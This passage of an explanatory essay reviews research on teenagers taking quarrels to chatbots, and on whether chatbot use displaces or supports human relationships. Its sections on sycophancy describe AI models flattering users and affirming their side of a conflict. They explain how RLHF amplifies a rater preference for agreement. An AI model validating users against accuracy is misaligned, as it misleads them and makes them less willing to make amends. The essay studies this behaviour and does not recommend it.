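### Can teenagers learn this outside the relationship?

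Teenagers can probably learn some of what conflict teaches outside the argument itself, so using a chatbot doesn't necessarily reduce that learning. If children gain from disagreement because they have to explain and justify themselves, anyone who makes them do so might help, such as a parent or counsellor. A chatbot that prompts them to consider the other person's view might help too, though most chatbots are quicker to agree. People also learn from quarrels long after they end. Laursen and Hafen cite research in which adults drew on memories of childhood family conflict when raising their own children.

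Marital therapists assume that an outsider can improve the way two people argue, and school relationship courses are based on a similar assumption. But couples in therapy still have each other to practise with. A teenager who asks a chatbot for advice may go back to the other person and use it, or may consider the matter settled without talking to them.

Some parts of a quarrel are easier to rehearse than others. A girl can work out in advance why her friend was hurt and what to offer her. It is harder to prepare to stay calm when the friend brings up something unfair, and she can't repair the friendship without the friend. According to the Center for the Developing Adolescent, teenagers told Lee's team in December 2024 interviews that they liked AI because it didn't judge them and its advice came without repercussions. That makes a chatbot a comfortable place to practice an apology, but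 the girl still doesn't learn what it is like when the apology goes badly.

Teenagers without a chatbot don't always get much practice with people, either. The Nuffield Foundation essay reports that more than 1,200 council-run youth centres in England and Wales, over two-thirds of the total, closed between 2011 and 2023. It argues that these closures have left young people with fewer chances to argue and make up. It raises the concern that AI may fill the gap by replacing relationships, but accepts that AI could also offer real support. None of the studies of conflict described above involved a chatbot, so they can't show which of these two outcomes is more common.

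## Why do chatbots agree so readily, and what does that teach?

Suppose a 15-year-old boy promises to watch his girlfriend's football match, goes to a friend's house instead and tells her only afterwards. She is furious, and he asks a chatbot which of them was right. The chatbot could validate him by saying that everyone needs time with friends and that her anger sounds like pressure, or it could ask him when he knew he wasn't going and how long she might have spent looking for him.

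Arizona State's idea of maladaptive relational learning assumes that when a teenage boy tells a chatbot about a quarrel, the reply validates him. This raises two concerns. The reply may harden his view of the quarrel, so that he never apologises. After enough such replies, he may also come to expect his girlfriend and friends to agree with him as readily. Several experiments with adults bear on the first concern, but few studies have tested the second directly.

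### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when an accurate or useful answer would not. By this definition, plenty of agreement isn't sycophancy. If the boy had warned his girlfriend a week ahead and she had said she didn't mind, a chatbot would be right to take his side.

Chatbots probably agree so readily partly because of how companies train them. A language model first learns to continue text, which doesn't make it a good assistant. The company then shows people pairs of replies to the same message and asks which is better. It trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each reply. It then tunes the chatbot to produce replies that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters tend to favour replies that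 agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from ratings released by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected which reply raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the odds that a reply would be preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favored truthful replies.

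A preference that mild can still produce a very agreeable chatbot. Suppose raters prefer the validating reply to the questioning one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning such choices into scores, the chance that one reply beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A 60% chance corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning then raises the chatbot's expected score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The company chooses how much weight the penalty gets. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem, which for two replies comes to:

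new odds = original odds × e^(gap / penalty weight)

If the original model was equally likely to give the boy either reply, a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a validating reply by 1.5 to the tenth power, giving him about 58 validating replies for every questioning one. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, the same as the raters' own split. In this example, tuning with a low penalty weight turns the raters' slight preference for validation into a strong one.

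In this simplified example, the two replies differ only in whether they agree. Real replies also differ in accuracy, tone and length, and the score combines all of these. The example also assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that tuning reaches the exact optimum. The result depends on the original model too. If it had validated the boy only once in 1,000 replies, the same tuning would raise the share of validating replies to about 5%.

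Raters don't always favour agreement, either. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Replies about a quarrel are harder to judge than replies to factual questions, because a rater can't look up who was right.

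*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, so the 60% in the example is realistic for those ratings. In Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries, the split was almost even.

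The collections differed most on messages like the boy's, in which the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, the more agreeable reply won by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more lenient when the message is their own, but they haven't tested this, and the two collections differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, a company that trains on thumbs-up clicks from teenagers who have just had an argument will get a more sycophantic chatbot than one that pays strangers to judge the same replies.

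Chatbots can learn to agree from AI graders as well as from human ratings. Companies also use AI models to grade replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 guides that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Training a small model on them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with training on guides that stressed the opposite values.

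Information about the user had a larger effect. When the researchers put a short profile of the user just before the question, all 14 models they tested became more likely to agree inappropriately, by 7 points on average. A chatbot that has stored a lot of information about the boy may therefore be more likely to side with him than one that has none.

### How sycophantic are the chatbots of 2026?

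The best-known figure comes from a Stanford study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. It found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

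That 51% shows that models often disagree with the forum, but not that they lean towards the user. According to the preprint of the same title (2025), the models had to judge each poster either at fault or not at fault, and random answers would have cleared about half of them. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence of a lean, because there the researchers had human answers to the same questions, and people endorsed the user's action only 39% of the time.

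Those were models from 2025 and earlier. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All of them gave more considerations supporting the user than opposing them. Newer models were no worse than older ones on this measure, but there was no sign of steady improvement. The measure is broad and includes warranted support, since a sensible plan deserves more support than opposition.

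Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only agreement with claims that called for correction or at least some doubt. When given no information about the user, the 14 models tested agreed with such claims at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The boy's chance of being flattered therefore depends heavily on which app he opens. It also depends on how he asks, and "She's overreacting, isn't she?" is a riskier question than "Was I wrong?" The average rate was 34.2% when users sounded unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when they sounded open to it.

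All these researchers wrote or collected their own test messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) instead examined about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's account. In other cases it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

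Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users argued (18%) as when they didn't (9%). A boy who protests the questioning reply may therefore still get the validating one.

At a rate of 25%, a teenager who took ten quarrels to Claude could expect sycophancy in two or three of the conversations. That is enough to matter, but much less than the steady approval described in Arizona State's warning. Anthropic used another Claude model to grade the conversations, and people checked only a small subset, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A later test continued conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had trained the newer model on invented relationship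 problems, but it couldn't say how much of the drop was due to that training.

Laboratory results may not exactly match what a teenager sees on a phone. Researchers often query models through a programming interface, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the access method makes a difference.

### What a validating reply does to a quarrel

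In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophantic advice affects people. In two of them, each participant read one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum, on matters such as housework and relatives, and imagined being the person the forum had blamed. They then read a reply that either defended or blamed them.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own, such as one about leaving someone out or about boundaries in a relationship, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, try to improve matters or change their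 behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after validation | Willingness to make amends, after validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

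The effects were smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because a reply couldn't override what they already knew about them. Even so, one conversation changed people's ratings of how right they felt by a full point. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a validating one. Friendly wording made no difference to either judgement.

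One reason may be that the validating replies mentioned the other person less and included less about their point of view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests another mechanism by treating sycophancy as a sampling problem. The boy takes the reply as new evidence from a second opinion, but the chatbot has selected points that fit what he already thinks, so he becomes more certain without learning anything about his girlfriend's afternoon.

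People also rated the validating replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the validating model again for similar questions. They described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

Flattery can be hard to spot because it rarely takes the form of "you're right". Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had for two years led their girlfriend to believe they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

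The participants' average age was 38, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online panel for adults. The effects didn't vary significantly with participants' demographics, so they probably aren't limited to middle-aged people. But the experiments can't show how 15-year-olds would respond.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition (they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval), so they compared people the AI defended with people it criticised. Some of the gap may come from the criticism making people more contrite.

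Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 adults, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model blamed the other person no more afterwards than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. They could still have felt more in the right themselves, which is what Cheng and colleagues asked about. Even so, the result offers some reassurance that one flattering conversation doesn't turn people against each other.

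More apologising isn't always better, either. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault. If the girlfriend had been reading the boy's messages and forbidding him to see his friends, a chatbot that called his behaviour unreasonable would push him to apologise to someone who was controlling him. Ha worries that a flattering chatbot could encourage a coercive boyfriend, but one that always criticised its user could do as much damage when the user is the one being coerced.

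### Don't friends take sides too?

Friends also validate people, and their validation seems to work the same way. In the second experiment in the table, Cheng and colleagues showed everyone replies written by AI but told some participants that a person had written them. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A best friend who tells the boy that his girlfriend is overreacting may leave him just as stubborn as a chatbot would.

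If chatbots are worse, it must be because they validate more often or because nothing corrects them afterwards. The evidence that they validate more often is weak for teenagers. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, who are unlikely to be the people a 15-year-old asks first. His best friend may well take his side more than a quarter of the time. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their July 2026 reply to a letter in *Science*, the researchers accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an assistant.

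The argument about correction is stronger, though it rests more on reasoning than on data. The friend probably knows the girlfriend and may hear her version at school on Monday. He may also get tired of the subject, or have a row of his own a month later and need the boy to listen and support him. A chatbot has only the account the boy typed, and it never needs anything from him in return.

The boy could also tell the chatbot to disagree with him, and a current model would generally do so. That helps only if he suspects that the first reply flattered him and wants criticism. Participants in the Stanford experiments mostly didn't notice the flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 adults try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, while 45% preferred one of the alternatives. Those who chose the sycophantic AI tended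 to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

Telling the chatbot to disagree doesn't give it any new information, either. It still has only his side of the story, and he can dismiss its objections because he asked for them. Asking it what his girlfriend might say would work better, and asking her directly would be best.

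### Do people come to expect the same from each other?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument before the Arizona State article appeared. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, she argues that young people who use chatbots as friends or therapists develop "a model of friendship and empathy based on what a machine can provide". Adults who read "I'll always be on your side" from a chatbot can compare it with a friend who went with them to the doctor or filled their fridge after a funeral. Children have had fewer such experiences and are still developing the capacity for empathy, so Turkle thinks they should not use AI that presents itself as an alternative to people.

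Turkle's objection goes beyond sycophancy. She calls what a chatbot offers "pretend empathy" because the chatbot has no body, no fear of illness and nothing at stake. On her view, even the questioning reply would teach the boy something false if it seemed to come from somebody who cared how things turned out. A company that stopped its chatbot from flattering users would meet Arizona State's criticism on this point more easily than Turkle's.

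In the same publication, Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, expects chatbots built for mental health care to have few unintended effects on relationships, provided that regulators do their job. Such a product uses the bond to get the user to do therapeutic work, whereas a companion app sells the bond itself. Darcy has an obvious interest in this distinction, but it is sensible. It is of little help to the boy, though, because he is probably using a general-purpose chatbot designed for neither purpose.

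Turkle's claim about what people learn is a prediction, and academic writers have mostly repeated it as a prediction. Sharma, Vohra and Vowels (2026), in *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, reviewed 130 studies and wrote only that relying on AI companions "may" reshape what people expect of relationships. Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, offer a theory of how adolescents bond with AI, which they say still needs measures and empirical tests.

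The closest thing to a direct test comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose five main studies involved 3,075 American adults. In one, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally go to for advice on a personal problem, then discussed the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand, and felt less need to talk about the problem further.

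The difference in expected effort was small (0.18 standard deviations) and only just reached statistical significance. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had talked to the sycophantic AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effects were somewhat stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

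A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social life than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The sycophantic group felt no less understood by other people, which was one of the study's main outcomes, and spent no less time with them.

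People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing accounted statistically for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The result fits the Arizona State authors' worry fairly well, since friends can seem more disappointing even when their behavior hasn't changed. But the researchers didn't ask whether participants now thought a friend ought to agree with them or reply at once, and they didn't observe how anyone treated their friends. The study's three weeks were also too short to show whether the effect grows or wears off.

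In the three-week study, the main effects of the sycophantic AI were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, even though they have less to compare the chatbot with. That counts a little against the idea that isolated teenagers are in particular danger of acquiring false expectations, though an isolated adult of 40 has usually had friends at some point, which may not be true of an isolated teenager.

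No known test of this kind has involved adolescents, whose results could differ from those of adults in either direction. As Turkle argues, a 15-year-old has less experience of relationships to compare with the chatbot's example. But 15-year-olds also spend most weekdays at school with peers who interrupt them, forget to reply and tell them when they are being foolish. Researchers could find out which matters more by having teenagers use a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for several weeks. Before and after, they could ask the teenagers how quickly a friend should answer a message and how often a girlfriend or boyfriend should admit to being wrong.

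## Do conversations with chatbots replace conversations with people?

Relational displacement, the other danger the Arizona State authors describe, depends on what the teenager would have done without a chatbot, not on how the chatbot replies. If a girl spends ten minutes asking ChatGPT about a falling-out, the chatbot has replaced a conversation if she would otherwise have called her friend, but not if she would have watched videos and told nobody.

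Researchers who study new media have three rival hypotheses about cases like hers. The displacement hypothesis is that the time and attention people give to a medium leave less for other people, and their relationships suffer. The compensation hypothesis is that people who already have too little company use the medium to make up for it. The stimulation hypothesis is that the medium helps people approach others, so they end up with more contact.

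| | Displacement | Compensation | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' contact with people before they take up chatbots | Similar to non-users' | Lower than non-users' | Similar to non-users' |
| Their contact afterwards | Falls | Stays low, though loneliness may ease | Rises |
| What a single survey would find | Users have less contact | Users have less contact | Users have more contact |

The bottom row is the reason much of the evidence is inconclusive. If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users see less of their friends, chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or they may have started using chatbots because they had few friends to see. Researchers need repeated measurements or an experiment to tell these apart. Each hypothesis may also be true of only some people.

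### The same argument about the internet

Displacement became a prominent worry in 1998, when Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues published "Internet paradox", a study of 169 people during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet largely to communicate. When they followed up the early users for "Internet paradox revisited" (2002), the ill effects had mostly disappeared. In a newer sample, internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, but worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support.

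In a 2007 survey of 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter of the University of Amsterdam tested whether online communication displaces time with friends or stimulates it. Their results favoured stimulation. Teenagers who used instant messaging more also spent more time with their friends and had better friendships, probably because most of their messages went to friends they already had. Public chatrooms, where they more often met strangers, had no such benefit. Chatbots differ from instant messaging in this respect because no other person receives the messages. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, similarly notes that the evidence for compensation comes mainly from older media and may not carry over to AI companions.

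### Loneliness over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the participants were 40 years old on average and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in any one period.

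People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. But people who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later, which the hypothesis does not predict. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

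In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a passing feeling of isolation is easier to change than a settled sense of being connected. That is plausible, but a result that appears on only one of the two measures may also be due to chance. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

Neither measure records how much time anyone spent with other people. People can feel more isolated while seeing their friends as often as before, so the study supports displacement only indirectly. Folk told 404 Media that the result would be consistent with people talking to AI instead of to someone more rewarding, but he didn't want to call it a "spiral", because something else in their lives could be causing both the chatbot use and the loneliness. The surveys included questions about major events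 such as a move or a break-up. These events didn't predict more chatbot use, but slowly drifting away from a group of friends wouldn't have counted as one.

### What Character.AI users want, and whom they see

Kraut has since worked on two studies of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. The first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A subgroup of 237 also donated their chat histories, and users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of those sessions.

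Some of this gap exists because the question allowed only one answer. Fictional role-play may also explain some of it. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and someone who writes a scene in which a character comforts them isn't necessarily looking for comfort. Even so, surveys that ask people for their main reason probably miss a lot of personal use.

Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in it. This is consistent with people using the app to compensate for a lack of close relationships, but there was little sign that it worked. People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and those with few friends did not seem to get any special benefit from using it this way. However, single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships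 to give companionship as their main reason for using the app.

The results for overall use, whatever its purpose, are more favourable to chatbots. Heavier users had higher well-being on average, and their well-being was less strongly associated with the size of their offline network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. But the same result also means that the association between heavy use and higher well-being was strongest among people with few friends. The coefficient works out at about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above.

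Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports instead that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. The regression in the paper shows the opposite pattern. The headline's "may worsen" also suggests a change over time, which the survey could not detect because it questioned each person only once.

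The team's second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did measure time with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, they asked how much time participants had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week. Participants who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being (β = 0.14).

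Multiplying the two coefficients gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that time with people would explain. For a user one standard deviation more intensive than average, this part alone would lower well-being by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether heavy users had started seeing people less or had seen few people all along.

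Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey, many because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't show how the missing people would have answered.

### Asking people whether AI has replaced their friends

Xiao asked people more directly whether displacement had happened to them. The 843 participants were Chinese, aged 18 to 29, and had all used an AI companion in the previous three months. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as that some of the time they used to spend with friends or family was now spent with AI.

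Heavier users agreed more with these statements and were lonelier. The answers about displacement statistically accounted for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness. This held mainly for people who define themselves through their close relationships. Among those who do so least, displacement explained no significant part of the link, perhaps because losing some time with others bothers them less.

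The survey also asked how often participants met friends or family. Companion use correlated much more weakly with the frequency of these meetings (−0.11) than with the belief that AI had taken time from people (0.44). Squaring these correlations shows that companion use shares about 1% of its variation with the frequency of meetings and about 20% with the belief.

One reason for the difference is that the statements named AI as the cause, as Xiao acknowledges, so someone who hardly used AI had little reason to agree with them. People may also remember spending an evening with a chatbot but forget that they had no other plans. The teenagers who told the Arizona State researchers that AI was replacing human connection may be right, but a person's impression of displacement can be much stronger than any change in how often they see people.

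### When researchers decide who uses the chatbot

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, but an experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose who uses one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

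The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between these groups. In the revised version, from October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Some of the earlier findings are still being repeated. For example, the review *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) says that personal conversations made people lonelier.

Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the study, like a survey, can't show that heavier use caused the difference. For example, someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and more reason to feel lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all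 reduces contact with people.

The expressive voice led people to spend 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, but their outcomes were not significantly worse. This is only slight evidence against the idea that more minutes with a chatbot mean more harm, because two extra minutes a day would be unlikely to affect a friendship much.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did have a comparison group. Its 183 participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, but the researchers did not assign how human people found it,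 so this difference may have other causes. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, but its results make it unlikely that ten minutes a day with a chatbot causes most adults to withdraw from other people within three weeks.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another first-year student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam still improved students' moods more than the journal did.

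Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks the chatbot may have fallen short because it didn't give students the chance to offer support. There are simpler explanations too. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, and that a third of the participants with human partners swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student might become a friend or somebody to sit with at lunch.

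This trial shows what people may lose when a chatbot replaces a person, but not how often that happens, because the researchers decided who would text whom. For a student who would otherwise have texted nobody, the journal is the fairer comparison, and students who texted the chatbot did no worse on loneliness than those who kept a journal, and better on mood.

### Experiments in which chatbots helped

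The best-known favourable result comes from De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Vannoy and colleagues, who describe the experiments in more detail, report that the benefit was largest after the first day and gradually shrank. Feeling heard was the strongest explanation for the benefit.

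The stimulation hypothesis predicts more contact with people, not just less loneliness. Two other experiments support that prediction. In one that Vannoy and colleagues review, college students talked to an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who talked about social interactions reported more contact with people the next day, and two days later they replied faster in a conversation with a stranger.

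In the other study, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The chatbot's optimism didn't seem to spoil it for them, even when the real conversation went differently. Dunn thinks the chatbot mainly helped people work out how to begin. This is close to the opposite of what the Arizona State authors fear, since using the chatbot made a hard conversation between two people more likely.

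In both experiments, though, the researchers told people to use the chatbot to think about someone else. Using an AI companion without that instruction may not have the same effect. In a six-week study that Vannoy and colleagues also cite, people became less lonely after using an AI companion but no more motivated to socialise.

### How these results can all be true

Many of the disagreements come from measuring at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt just after a chat, while Folk and Dunn waited four months. A chat can cheer someone up every evening but leave them as lonely as before at the end of the month, as happened to the students who texted Sam. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for a starving person with nothing else to eat but a bad replacement for meals.

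The short trials found no general withdrawal from people, which isn't surprising, because five or ten minutes a day with a chatbot takes little time away from others. Chatbots could more plausibly displace time with people when someone uses them for hours, but no researcher has randomly assigned anyone to do that. Such heavy use is rare among young people, according to the device records that Maheux and colleagues analysed.

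People with few friends may also benefit more, because they have less contact to lose. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. A large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found that the link between AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among lonely people. But in the Guangzhou survey, users who depended emotionally on the AI were lonelier. A chatbot may therefore be better than no company for an isolated person, but it may still harm them if they stop seeking any other company.

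Both processes may occur in the same group of people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times. Those who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A shy student could find comfort in a chatbot and, as a result, get less practice talking to people. The study was observational, so it can't confirm this explanation.

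### What nobody has measured in teenagers

Almost all of this evidence comes from adults. Participants averaged about 40 years old in the MIT and OpenAI trial and in Folk and Dunn's surveys, and about 30 in the Character.AI follow-up. The youngest groups were students and other young adults. No known study has recorded how much time teenagers spend with their friends before and after they start using chatbots.

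It's unclear how the adult results would differ for teenagers. Many adults live with a partner or see colleagues at work, and 38% of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial were married. Most teenagers have to spend the school day with people their own age. A chatbot can't replace that time, so it would mostly affect evenings, weekends and private conversations. A question about total hours with other people, like the one in the Character.AI follow-up, could easily miss those effects.

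It could also miss the kind of displacement that worries Ha most, in which a chatbot replaces certain conversations without reducing the time a teenager spends with people. A boy who asks a chatbot about a row with his girlfriend, and then plays football with his friends as usual, may have lost the one conversation in which he would have had to explain himself. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments with adults, a sycophantic AI made people feel less need to raise a problem with someone close to them, but didn't reduce the time they spent with others.

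The only evidence on teenagers comes from survey answers, such as those Robb and Mann collected, and personal accounts. *What Parents Can See* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found teenagers who described using AI instead of spending time with and confiding in friends, parents and romantic partners. Parents mostly noticed that their child talked to them less. They cannot easily see what happens between their child and the child's friends, which is a reason not to rely on parents' reports alone.

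These posts show that some teenagers experience displacement, but people who write about AI companions on Reddit aren't typical. Some of the posts fit compensation better. One writer treats an AI as a close friend "since making friends here has been hard", which suggests that the lack of friends came first.

People were talking to each other less before chatbots became popular, so a fall in teenagers' contact with friends wouldn't by itself show that chatbots were the cause. The Association for Psychological Science reports an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or about 28% in total. To separate the effect of chatbots from a decline like this, researchers would have to compare teenagers who start using them with similar teenagers who don't. Teenagers who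 don't use chatbots are getting harder to find, because most American teenagers already do.

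## Does confiding in a chatbot harm or help teenagers' mental health?

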